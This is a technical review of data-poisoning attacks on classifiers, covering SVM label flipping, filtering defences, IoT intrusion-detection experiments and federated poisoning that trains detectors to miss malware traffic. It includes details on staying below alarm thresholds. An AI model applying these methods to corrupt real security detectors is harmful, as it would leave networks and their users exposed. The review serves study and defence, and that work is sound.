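Much of the early work on classifiers concerned the support vector machine (SVM), then one of the most popular. A linear SVM gives each input a score f(x) = w·x + b and classifies it by the sign. With labels y of +1 and −1, training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

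½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term favours a wide margin between the classes. The second, the hinge loss, is zero for examples on the right side of the margin and grows steadily the further an example lies on the wrong side. C sets the balance between the two terms. Correct examples far from the boundary have no influence on it, so an SVM trained on clean data often depends on only a small part of that data. A false label can give one of these examples a large loss, and training then shifts the boundary to reduce that loss.

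Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, examined what happens when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Finding the most damaging set is very hard because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000, and in principle, measuring the damage from each one requires retraining the classifier. They therefore used a heuristic. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, later formally defined the optimal strategy, but they also had to use heuristics to solve it.

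### One crafted example

The following year the same three researchers let the attacker choose the features as well. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated this as a problem with two levels:

- Outer level: choose the features x of one added example so that the trained model's total hinge loss on a separate set of correctly labelled data is as large as possible.
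- Inner level: the trained model is whatever SVM results from the original training data plus that example.

An example that looks very damaging to the current model may do little once the model has retrained on it, so the attacker must anticipate how retraining will change the model. Biggio and colleagues showed that an SVM's solution usually changes smoothly when one training example moves slightly. An attacker can therefore predict the effect of a small change to the example, make it, retrain the model and repeat. This procedure finds a damaging example, but not necessarily the most damaging one.

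They tested it on handwritten digits, in the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each linear SVM trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started with an ordinary image under the wrong label, which raised the error much less. As the attack progressed, the image changed to resemble the class it was labeled as. For example, the foot of a 7 labeled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1. Adding more images raised the error further, though results varied a lot between runs.

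One poisoned image in 101 is a poisoning rate of about 1%, but the result doesn't carry over to 1% of a large dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises the small training sets in this early work. When the researchers attacked a linear SVM trained to separate the digits 1 and 7 on the standard benchmark, the best available attacks raised its error by only 2.4 percentage points at 3% poison.

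Biggio and colleagues also assumed that their 2012 attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data. They called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. A more serious limit, which they also pointed out, is that their attacker controls the label of the added example, which a clean-label attacker does not.

The attacker must also produce a real input that has the chosen feature values. This is trivial for digit images, because the features are the pixels. A flow's duration, packet count and byte count depend on each other, and no real connection has more packets than its bytes allow. Biggio and colleagues left this problem open. It probably makes crafted examples harder to use against a flow-based detector than against an image classifier. Label flipping avoids the problem because it leaves the features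 unchanged.

### When filtering limits the damage

A natural defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. As Kloft and Laskov had done for anomaly detection, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a limit on the worst-case damage, here for classifiers such as SVMs that train on filtered data. Let ε be the number of added examples divided by the number of clean ones. Then, for any fixed model,

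worst-case loss ≲ average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss of any example that passes the filter

The right-hand side limits the damage from any attack of that size, and the defender can look for the model that minimizes it. Suppose the average clean loss is 0.05 and ε is 0.03. If no permitted example can have a loss above 3, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14. Since the average hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, at most about 14% of verdicts can be wrong. If a permitted example can have a loss of 30, the limit rises to 0.95, which is too high to be useful. A filter therefore has to exclude examples that could have a very high loss, but it need not catch every false one.

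Steinhardt and colleagues studied a filter that discards examples too far from the centre of their labelled class. They first gave it the true centres, which no real defender would know. For the digits 1 and 7, the error stayed at or below 4% under every attack they tried, even when the amount of poison, ε, was 30%, and they certified that no attack would push it above 7%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Even with the true centres, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 possible words as features, many of them irrelevant, which made it easier to create harmful examples that looked normal.

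They then had the filter compute the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real filter must. They could still certify the digits as safe at ε up to 5%. At an ε of 30%, the error reached 40%. The added examples had shifted the class centres and changed which examples the filter accepted, much as poison points shift the centre of an anomaly detector. The difference between 4% and 40% error came entirely from letting the filter learn from the data it was supposed to clean. A defender with even a small set of examples from a trusted source can reduce this problem.

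The limit is approximate and assumes a large dataset, clean data that doesn't depend heavily on its own outliers, and a convex loss, which has no false minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't meet the last condition. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same group of researchers designed attacks that got past filters of this general kind.

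### When the data limits the damage

Some datasets resist poisoning without any filter. Suya and colleagues proved for simple distributions, and found in experiments, that linear models withstand poisoning when the classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the permitted range of poison examples is small. They attacked linear SVMs at a 3% poisoning rate.

| Task | Error before | Rise in error (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ permitted range |
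|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Income from census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Spam email without borderline cases | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model with a low error rate before an attack can still be vulnerable to poisoning. The spam model, with an initial error of 0.2%, was the most fragile in the table. Poisoning raised its error to 34.8%, and a filter reduced that only to 28.8%. The income model was wrong about a fifth of the time before the attack but hardly got worse. Many published intrusion detectors have accuracy above 99%, but that figure alone doesn't show how they would cope with poisoning. A better guide would be how far apart attacks and benign flows lie compared with the range of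 values an attacker can produce. Byte counts and durations can vary enormously, so how these features are scaled and capped may matter a good deal.

All these limits concern average error, so they offer little protection to a small group. A model can meet a guarantee of at most 4% error while misclassifying every member of a group that makes up no more than 4% of the data. Jagielski and colleagues tested several existing defences against their subgroup attacks and found that they had clear limitations. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can work for models that judge each group by its own examples. The defender cannot tell whether a small group's unusual labels are poisoned or genuine.

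Suya and colleagues discuss a conjecture that the number of corrupted training examples any learner can tolerate for a particular input is roughly proportional to N/n. Here N is the size of the training set, and n is the number of clean examples the most efficient possible learner would need to classify that input correctly. With 100,000 training flows, a detector could tolerate on the order of 2,000 corrupted flows and still recognise a simple flood that can be learned from 50 examples. For a subtle intrusion that takes 5,000 examples to learn, it could tolerate only about 20. The value of n is rarely known in practice, and Suya and colleagues think the estimate may be too pessimistic when the attacker can only add data.

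## 2018 to 2026: label-flipping experiments on IoT traffic

To test label flipping on IoT traffic, researchers need recordings in which they know which flows were attacks. Mirai, the malware that spread through cameras and routers in 2016, gave them a reason to make such recordings. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) explains that Mirai broke into devices by trying usernames and passwords from a list of 60 common ones. An infected device then waited for orders, usually to help flood a target with traffic. After Mirai's source code leaked, researchers could infect devices in their own laboratories and label the traffic reliably, because they had launched the attacks themselves.

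Five public datasets support most of the later work.

| Dataset | What it contains | Rows in the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT (2018) | Traffic statistics from nine devices infected with Mirai and Bashlite, another botnet | 1,018,298 |
| Bot-IoT (2018) | Floods, scans and data theft on a simulated network | 3,668,522 |
| ToN-IoT (2019) | Network flows, sensor readings and system logs, with floods, scans and other attacks | 461,043 |
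| Edge-IIoTset (2022) | Industrial IoT traffic with 14 kinds of attack | 2,219,201 |
| CICIoT2023 (2023) | Traffic from 105 devices with 33 kinds of attack | 1,048,575 |

The row counts for N-BaIoT, Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023 come from *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026). The CICIoT2023 count is exactly the number of rows that fit under a header in a spreadsheet, so their copy of the dataset was probably cut off.

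The balance between attacks and benign traffic varies enormously. Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021), in *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, count only 477 benign rows in the version of Bot-IoT listed above, a 5% sample of the full dataset. A detector that flagged every row as an attack would be 99.987% accurate on it. If an attacker relabelled just 1% of the attacks as benign, the mislabelled rows would outnumber the truly benign ones 77 to 1.

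### Random flips and a scoring problem

In *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull (2020) tested four models on ToN-IoT and on UNSW-NB15, an older dataset of general network traffic. The models were a random forest, which combines many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones; a small neural network; and naive Bayes, a simple model that treats every feature as independent evidence. The researchers flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, in both directions.

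With clean ToN-IoT labels, every model except naive Bayes was over 99% accurate. Recall fell to about 91% with 5% of the labels flipped, and the random forest's recall was 56.5% with 30% flipped. In theory, averaging over many trees should protect a forest almost completely against 5% of scattered false labels, so these results are much worse than expected.

Much of the loss may come from scoring the detector against false labels. ToN-IoT has 161,043 attacks and 300,000 benign rows. Suppose a detector makes no errors, but 20% of the labels used to score it are false. Then 128,834 attacks and 60,000 benign rows are labelled "attack". The detector flags only the real attacks, so its recall appears to be 128,834 out of 188,834, or 68.2%.

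| Labels flipped | Apparent recall of a perfect detector | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.1% | 91.3% (neural network) |
| 20% | 68.2% | 68.3% (gradient boosting) |
| 30% | 55.6% | 56.5% (random forest) |

The match is close enough to need an explanation. A detector that had memorised the false labels would not produce these figures either, because its recall at 30% flipping would be about 70% when scored against the true labels. Dunn and colleagues describe the flipping as an attack on the training data, but they tested the models by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of a dataset for testing. If they flipped the labels before dividing the data, the test portions contained false labels too.

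The experiment still gives some information about the models. At 30% flipping, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 18.7%. The random forest's rate was 20.2%, compared with 25.2% for gradient boosting and about 28% for the neural network, so the forest was probably affected least. Naive Bayes's recall rose to 91.2%, but only because it had begun to flag almost everything, including 80.1% of the benign traffic.

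Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a linear SVM on Bot-IoT and flipped up to half of the labels. At 50%, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.613 when they chose the labels at random, and to 0.913 when they chose the examples nearest the decision boundary. They concluded that random flipping would serve an attacker better. But false labels seem to have affected this scoring as well, because precision also fell, to between 0.61 and 0.62. The data has only 477 benign rows, and so at most 477 possible false alarms, which means precision against the true labels would have stayed above 99.9%. The starting recall of 1.0 is also uncertain, because elsewhere they report 85.9% for the clean model.

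The same problem probably explains the results in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* (Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2023), which trained a neural network on general network traffic. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% when 10% of the labels were flipped, to 78% at 20%, and to 29% at 70%. Average recall across the traffic types fell much faster, from 88% to 38% at 10% flipping.

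That dataset has 2.27 million benign flows but only 1,956 botnet flows. If a tenth of the benign flows receive random attack labels, each of the 14 attack types gains about 16,000 false examples, and most flows labelled "botnet" are really benign. A perfect detector scored against these labels would have an average recall of about 34%, close to the reported 38%. None of these three experiments gives a reliable count of missed attacks.

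### Relabelling attacks as benign

In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT* (2022), Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues avoided this problem by flipping labels only in the training portion of each cross-validation round. They took 20,000 rows from Bot-IoT, including all 477 benign ones, and trained one SVM with a flat boundary and one with a curved boundary. They then flipped the labels of the examples nearest to or farthest from the boundary. Since 97.6% of the rows were attacks, nearly every flip labeled an attack as benign.

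With clean labels, recall was 99%. It fell to 65–76% at 30% flipping and to 47–52% at 50%. Precision never dropped below 95%. Many more misses and few extra false alarms are what one would expect from one-way flipping.

The labels were not flipped at random, which helps explain the surprisingly large loss. Flipping 30% of them at random should leave the clearest attacks detectable, but flipping the farthest examples relabels whole regions of the feature space, and the SVM learns that those regions are benign. Flipping the farthest examples did somewhat more damage than flipping the nearest ones. For the curved boundary with 30% of labels flipped, recall was 65% and 72%, respectively.

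Abrishami and colleagues also restricted the flips to one type of attack. They selected the half of all examples farthest from the boundary and relabelled only the scans among them, which reduced overall recall to 74%. Scans made up about a third of the attacks, so if all the additional misses were scans, the detector missed roughly three quarters of the scans. The same procedure reduced recall to 81% when applied to ordinary denial-of-service floods and to 93% when applied to distributed ones, which come from many machines at once. Distributed floods tended to lie closer to the boundary, so the attacker flipped fewer of them, and the difference doesn't show that they are harder to hide.

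Famera and colleagues chose which labels to flip by source port. They used MedBIoT, a dataset of traffic from 83 real and emulated devices infected with three botnets. The most common source port among the malicious packets was port 23, used by an old remote-login service. They relabelled the malicious packets from that port as benign on one of four simulated devices that jointly trained a neural network.

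The attack had no measurable effect. Over ten runs, average test accuracy was 70% with poisoning and 69% without. But individual runs ranged from 53% to 89% with poisoning and from 54% to 81% without, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. The paper also doesn't report separate recall for traffic from port 23, where any damage should have appeared. The attack may have been too small, since the random distribution of data left about three quarters of the malicious packets from that port correctly labeled.

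Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms*, tested the same kind of label flipping on two anomaly detectors, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. They changed 30% of the attack labels in ToN-IoT to "normal" before retraining both models. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal examples. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats an example as suspicious if a few splits separate it from the rest.

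Both learn only from rows labelled normal, so the false labels put attacks into their training data. Attacks would make up about 14% of these rows, based on the class sizes Zahoor and colleagues give. They report that performance fell significantly but show the poisoned results only as charts.

The results before poisoning are a weak baseline. Recall was 1.00 for the one-class SVM and 0.08 for the isolation forest. The isolation forest already missed 92% of attacks, so we can't learn much from it about the effect of poisoning. The SVM's perfect recall is also suspicious, because a column called "label" appears among the most important features. If the models could use that column, they were given the correct labels as input.

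### Four models on three datasets

In the broadest comparison, from April 2026, Wulnye and colleagues trained a random forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression and a deep neural network on CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. Logistic regression has a flat decision boundary, like a linear SVM, and needs little enough computing power to suit small devices.

On clean data, the neural network and both tree models scored about 99% on Edge-IIoTset. On N-BaIoT, gradient boosting had an accuracy of 99.96%, compared with 91.54% for the random forest and 90.30% for logistic regression. On CICIoT2023, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%.

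This is probably because the F1 score is an average over all the classes, which, unlike accuracy, gives a rare attack as much weight as a common one. With 33 attack types plus benign traffic, a detector would average 74.24% if nearly nine classes scored zero and the rest were perfect. So the forest probably handled several rare attacks badly even before the poisoning. It might still have flagged them as other attacks, which would not count as misses.

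Wulnye and colleagues then poisoned the data in four ways:

- **Label flipping** did the most damage. Accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest losses for logistic regression and the neural network. The tree models held up better but still lost a notable amount.
- **Outlier injection** adds extreme or noisy values. The tree models kept their high scores on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT, while logistic regression and the neural network lost precision and recall on CICIoT2023.
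- **Feature impersonation** changes malicious examples so that they resemble benign traffic. It sharply reduced the scores of logistic regression and the neural network on CICIoT2023 but had little effect on the other two datasets.
- **Synthetic outliers** are fabricated, statistically abnormal examples. Logistic regression suffered moderately on CICIoT2023 and slightly on N-BaIoT, and the other models remained largely stable.

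The paper mentions varying levels of contamination but doesn't state a poisoning rate for any of these attacks. A 40% loss would indicate a much more vulnerable detector if the attacker controlled 5% of the labels than if they controlled half. The paper also doesn't say in which direction the labels changed, and it presents the poisoned results only as charts of accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

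The number of extra missed attacks is therefore unknown. Some of the lost accuracy may come from mistaking one kind of attack for another, and a detector could miss every instance of a rare attack with hardly any effect on accuracy.

Overall accuracy can hide such a loss, as an experiment with vehicle recordings shows. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the training data) as cars caused the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up about 3% of the examples.

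### Why the results differ

| Study | Data and models | Labels changed | Reported result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | ToN-IoT; two tree models, neural network, naive Bayes | 5–30%, random, both directions | Recall of 56.5% for the random forest at 30% | Test labels probably flipped too |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Bot-IoT; linear SVM | 5–50%, random or near the boundary | Recall of 0.613 (random) or 0.913 (near) at 50% | Test labels probably flipped too |
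| Abrishami and colleagues | Bot-IoT; two SVMs | 5–50%, nearly all attack to benign | Recall of 65–76% at 30% | Only 477 benign rows |
| Famera and colleagues | MedBIoT; neural network | Malware from port 23 at one of four devices | No measurable change in accuracy | Large differences between runs |
| Zahoor and colleagues | ToN-IoT; isolation forest, one-class SVM | 30% of attacks to normal | Significant decline, shown in charts | Doubtful clean baseline |
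| Wulnye and colleagues | CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset, N-BaIoT; two tree models, logistic regression, neural network | Rate and direction not stated | Accuracy down by up to 40% | No count of missed attacks |

Random forests' advantage in tolerating false labels is the most consistent finding, and it also appears outside network security. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy on images of digits when 20% of the labels were false, while a random forest remained comparatively stable. This fits the expectation that majority voting among a forest's trees limits the effect of scattered false labels.

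The evidence on neural networks and gradient boosting is less clear. Dunn and colleagues found little difference between their neural network and the tree models up to 20% flipping. Their network had only two hidden layers of 15 units, and their boosted trees had at most five levels, which limited how much either could memorise false labels. Larger networks and deeper trees might do worse, so the settings may matter as much as the type of model. None of these results shows that a forest can withstand false labels concentrated in one group of flows.

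The choice of model also affects how well a defence works. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately corrupted examples, on detectors that learn continuously. The best detector had a recall of 0.906 at the highest label-flipping rate, reported as 1.0. That result is hard to interpret, because a detector trained only on inverted labels should get almost everything wrong. Adversarial training didn't help all the models consistently, and a different model did best against added noise.

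The results also differ partly because some studies flipped labels in only one direction while others flipped both classes, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The SVMs with 65% to 76% recall and near-perfect precision are the clearest example on IoT data of the effect of one-way flipping.

The effect of poisoning also depends on the dataset. Feature impersonation failed on the two datasets where Wulnye and colleagues' best models scored around 99% or higher on every measure, but it damaged two models on CICIoT2023. This fits the earlier finding that linear models resist poisoning when the classes lie far apart. The random forest also exceeded 99% accuracy on CICIoT2023, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a dataset is easy to classify, and the scores for rare classes are a better warning sign.

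### Checking the labels before training

If similar flows usually have the same label, a defender can look for exceptions. Nearest-neighbour relabelling compares every training example with the examples most similar to it. If most of those have the opposite label, it changes the example's label to match.

Abrishami and colleagues tested this method with ten neighbours after flipping 30% of the labels at random. In a set of 20,000 examples, that is about 6,000 false labels. After relabelling, an average of 546 remained:

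- 384 attacks had been correct, but the method changed them to benign.
- 123 attacks still had the false benign label from the original flipping.
- 30 benign examples had been correct, but the method changed them to attacks.
- 9 benign examples still had the false attack label.

That is a reduction of about 91%, yet they concluded that the method was not a powerful defence. Their caution was reasonable, because after the repair the "benign" class contained 507 attacks and only 438 genuine benign examples. A dataset with more benign traffic would probably give a better result. They didn't train a detector on the repaired labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much recall would recover.

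Relabelling keeps all the data, but it made 414 correct labels wrong. A defender could instead delete the examples that the same test marks as suspicious. This would remove about 6,280 of the 20,000 examples, or 31%, and leave 132 false labels. It would also remove about a third of the 477 benign examples, which are already scarce.

Dunn and colleagues describe a more direct check called "reject on negative impact". The defender trains one model on a trusted base set and another on the same set plus the new data. If the second model is significantly less accurate, the defender rejects the new data. They note that the check is complex to run and can throw away useful information. Because it relies on accuracy, the check could also accept false labels that hide only a rare attack.

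Nearest-neighbour checks have a similar weakness. If an attacker relabels most of one camera's malicious flows, the method may even change the few remaining correct labels to match the false ones. Abrishami and colleagues suggest that the method may work against attacks on specific examples, but this is probably true only if those examples are isolated from each other.

Another option is to have a person review some of the labels. Abrishami (2022), in *An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise*, first makes a decision tree robust to false labels, then uses active learning to select the examples it classifies with the least confidence for review. This removed up to 98% of the label noise in experiments on IoT data, but it requires a reviewer's time. Abrishami proposes the method as a defence against random flipping. A group of flows that all carry the same false label is harder to catch,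 because the tree may classify them with high confidence, so they would never be selected for review.

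## 2019 to 2026: poisoning federated detectors through compromised devices

Defenders need to see the training data to check its labels, but federated learning withholds that data from them by design. The central server's operator receives only model updates and has to judge each site by a long list of numbers.

Federated learning suits home networks because it keeps traffic data in the home, and traffic from a camera or a light switch can reveal when people are there and what they do. But because the homes share a model, a hacked device in one can affect the detector in all the others.

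### DÏoT and federated averaging

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, described what they believed was the first anomaly-based intrusion detector trained by federated learning, and presented it at a conference in 2019. A security gateway in each home trains a separate model for each type of device, so a smart plug's model only has to cover the few things a smart plug does.

DÏoT handles traffic rather like text, turning each packet into a symbol that stands for seven properties: direction, the type of port at each end, length, control flags, protocol, and the time since the previous packet. A neural network then estimates each symbol's probability from the 20 before it. A packet counts as anomalous if its probability is below 1%, and the gateway raises an alarm if more than half the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous.

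DÏoT's designers recorded traffic from 33 consumer devices and infected five of them with Mirai. The detector flagged 95.6% of the attack windows and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use of 14 devices in real homes. It caught all of the scanning and 89% of the flooding, but only a third of the windows in which an infected device was waiting for commands.

Sharing training across homes helps because a single plug produces very little traffic. For two plugs from one manufacturer, the false alarms stopped only once the model had trained on nearly 25 hours of traffic. Ten homes could supply that with 2.5 hours each. Dividing the training data among 15 gateways lowered the detection rate only slightly, from 95.60% to 94.07%.

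The server combines the models by federated averaging:

G = Σ (sᵢ / s) Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the list of weights from gateway i, sᵢ is the number of data samples that gateway trained on, and s is the total number of samples across all gateways. The server sends the average G back to the gateways, each gateway trains it further on local traffic, and the cycle repeats.

Now suppose that gateways with a share f of the data have poisoned models Wₚ, and that all the honest gateways agree on Wₕ. The average becomes

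G = (1 − f)Wₕ + f Wₚ = Wₕ + f(Wₚ − Wₕ)

so a poisoned fifth of the data moves the shared model a fifth of the way towards the poisoned one. What counts is the share of data, not of gateways. If 20 homes in 100 each add 35 malicious packets to every 100 benign ones, and the other homes have the same amount of benign traffic, the 20 homes hold about 25% of the data.

Moving the model a fifth of the way may not be enough to hide anything, but the next round starts from the shifted model. Honest gateways reverse the shift only as far as their own traffic contradicts it, and a home that has never had malware has no malware traffic to learn from. Suppose honest training undoes a tenth of the shift each round. The shift then grows from x to f + 0.9(1 − f)x.

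| Poisoned share of the data | Shift after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 52% | 71% |
| 25% | 25% | 42% | 53% | 61% | 77% |

If the detector stopped flagging the malware once the model had moved halfway, an attacker with 25% of the data would succeed in the third round, one with 20% would succeed in the fourth, and one with 5% would never succeed. These exact numbers are only illustrative, because a real neural network doesn't respond in proportion to its weights. But the attacker's share of the data limits how far the attacker can move the model, much as it did in Kloft and Laskov's model of a single detector, and a minority share can be enough to succeed.

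DÏoT assumed that nobody had compromised the gateways and that new devices stayed clean for long enough for the system to learn their normal behaviour. The paper acknowledged that an attacker could poison later retraining, and expected gateways to filter out suspicious traffic before training on it. A firmware update can also trigger alarms for the same type of device at many gateways at once. The service can then cancel the alarms and learn the new behaviour, but a malware outbreak would look much the same, so the paper suggested that a human expert confirm the decision.

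### An attacker who controls only devices

Three of DÏoT's six designers and a new co-author soon attacked the system themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, presented in February 2020, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls ordinary devices behind some of the gateways, either by infecting them or by buying and connecting them. Earlier attacks on federated learning often required control of a participant, which in DÏoT would be the gateway, usually the best-protected machine in the house.

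The attacker in this scenario knows how the detector works, including its parameters, but can't change anything on the gateways or the server. They control devices in fewer than half of the homes.

An infected device mixes a small amount of malware traffic into its normal traffic. If few enough packets in a window look strange, the gateway raises no alarm and trains on the whole window as normal traffic. This is clean-label poisoning, because the attacker never changes a label. Over several rounds, the shared model comes to classify the malware's traffic as normal, and the attacker can then send it without raising an alarm, even in homes that never had an infected device.

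The researchers used recordings of 46 devices, 18 from a smart home and 28 from an office, and 13 kinds of Mirai traffic from five infected devices. They split each device type's traffic among simulated gateways, with about 3,000 packets for each.

Their "poisoned data rate" is the amount of malicious traffic divided by the amount of benign traffic, so a rate of 35% means 35 malicious packets for every 100 benign ones, or 26% of the total. With 3,000 benign packets, that is 1,050 malicious ones, about as many as Mirai sends in 1.5 seconds of ordinary scanning.

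The researchers first measured how much malware traffic they could add before DÏoT raised an alarm, increasing the amount in each of 7,688 windows from five types of device. On average, the alarm went off when there were 36.7% as many malicious packets as normal ones, give or take 6.5 points. That is roughly 67 malicious packets in a window of 250, although the alarm rule requires more than 125 anomalous ones. This is probably because malicious packets also make the normal packets after them look improbable, which DÏoT's designers had seen in an example from a smart plug.

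The main experiment used traffic from a weather station, divided among 100 gateways. When 20 of them had poisoned data, at a poisoning rate of 35%, the shared model accepted every malicious sample and still classified all benign traffic correctly. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "backdoor accuracy" of 100%, meaning a false negative rate of 100% on the attacker's traffic. They report complete success for every share of affected gateways they tried, except 5% or less.

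"Backdoor" is a slightly misleading name here, because the poisoned detector misses the malware's own traffic without the attacker later adding a special pattern to it. Anyone else who used the same malware would get past the detector too.

The 35% result has weaknesses. The rate is close to the average limit of 36.7%, so the detector would probably have flagged quite a few of the windows and kept them out of the training data. The result also comes from a single type of device. The infected devices in DÏoT's recordings were cameras, plugs and a router, so the malicious traffic presumably came from those rather than a weather station. The tests against defences are more convincing because the attack worked there at 20%, well below the limit.

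### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on the server. The first removes models that differ from the rest. They measured the distance between every pair of models, sorted them into two clusters and discarded the smaller cluster. They meant this to represent a family of published defences.

In this test, 25 of 100 models were poisoned. At a poisoned data rate of 30%, the clustering found the poisoned models and removed them. At 20% it failed, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all of the attacker's traffic. The unpoisoned models already differed from each other, and at 20% the poisoned models were no more different from the rest than many unpoisoned ones were.

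The second defence tries to limit the effect of malicious updates without identifying who sent them. The server shrinks any update above a fixed size (clipping) and adds random noise to the combined model to try to drown out small malicious changes. The researchers set the size limit from the updates of honest gateways and tested a range of noise levels. At rates of 20% or more, the attack still succeeded completely after four rounds, even with the strongest noise.

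That noise also cut benign accuracy to 94.2%, which means a false positive rate of 5.8%. DÏoT's designers had estimated that a 0.67% rate would mean around eight false alarms a day in their 14-device test. If the two rates are comparable, 5.8% would mean about 70 a day. Clipping works against attackers who send huge updates, but a gateway that has honestly trained on slightly poisoned traffic sends an update of normal size.

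### Participants who change labels

DÏoT has no labels to corrupt, but in federated classifiers a dishonest participant can flip labels before training, and the server receives only the resulting model. Poisoning one device in four had no measurable effect in the small MedBIoT experiment, but later tests with more attackers found a measurable effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023), Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues relabelled normal traffic in Edge-IIoTset as attacks, so their experiment concerns false alarms rather than misses. In their first test, which kept all the data in one place, they relabelled 60% of the normal traffic, and all three of their neural networks misclassified every normal flow. This matches what the theory of random flipping predicts when more than half of a class has false labels. Two of the networks still recognised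 most attack types about as well as before, while the third failed on nearly all of them.

They then trained a model across ten participants and measured its accuracy on 15 classes of traffic.

| Traffic at the different sites | Malicious participants | Accuracy in round 9 | Accuracy in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0 of 10 | 94.91% | 94.93% |
| Similar | 3 of 10 | 20.91% | 94.33% |
| Similar | 7 of 10 | 7.55% | 85.98% |
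| Different | 0 of 10 | 94.17% | 94.18% |
| Different | 3 of 10 | 93.70% | 94.00% |
| Different | 7 of 10 | 93.99% | 30.04% |

Ferrag and colleagues emphasise the fall in accuracy from 94.18% to 30.04%. That fall took seven malicious participants in ten, and one round earlier accuracy was still 93.99%. The damage appeared and disappeared from round to round, so the final round summarises it poorly. When the model only had to separate normal traffic from attacks, it ended at 100% accuracy in every case, even with seven malicious participants.

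Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025) studied a layered federated system in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*. They found that accuracy fell by 10.53% even with very few compromised participants, and that recall fell mainly for the classes the attackers had chosen. Their defence identified all the malicious participants and kept accuracy at its original 95%.

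### Replacing the average

An average is easy to distort, so several defences replace it. Suppose five gateways send the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0 for one weight. The average is 1.16, but the median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 0.23. The server repeats the chosen calculation for every weight in the model.

Krum compares whole models. For each model, it adds up the distances to the nearest n − m − 2 other models, where n is the number of participants and m is the number of attackers, which the defender has to guess. It then adopts the model with the smallest total. Multi-Krum selects several models this way and averages them.

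These methods limit the effect of extreme values like the 5.0, but a careful attacker can stay within the range of the honest values and still shift the result, especially when the honest sites differ widely. Suppose eight honest gateways send 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, with a median of 0.45. Two attackers who both send 0.8 raise the median to 0.55. If the honest values had run only from 0.40 to 0.47, two attackers sending 0.47 would have raised it by just 0.01.

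*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) compared several methods on two IoT datasets, CICIoT2023 and ToN-IoT, with 100 simulated clients. The figures below are F1 scores with moderately uneven data. In the last two columns, 30% of the clients were malicious and either flipped labels at random in half of their data or added random noise to their updates.

| Method | No attack | Label flipping | Random noise |
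|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.831 | 0.412 | 0.387 |
| Krum | 0.794 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.823 | 0.752 | 0.741 |
| FedSecure | 0.891 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

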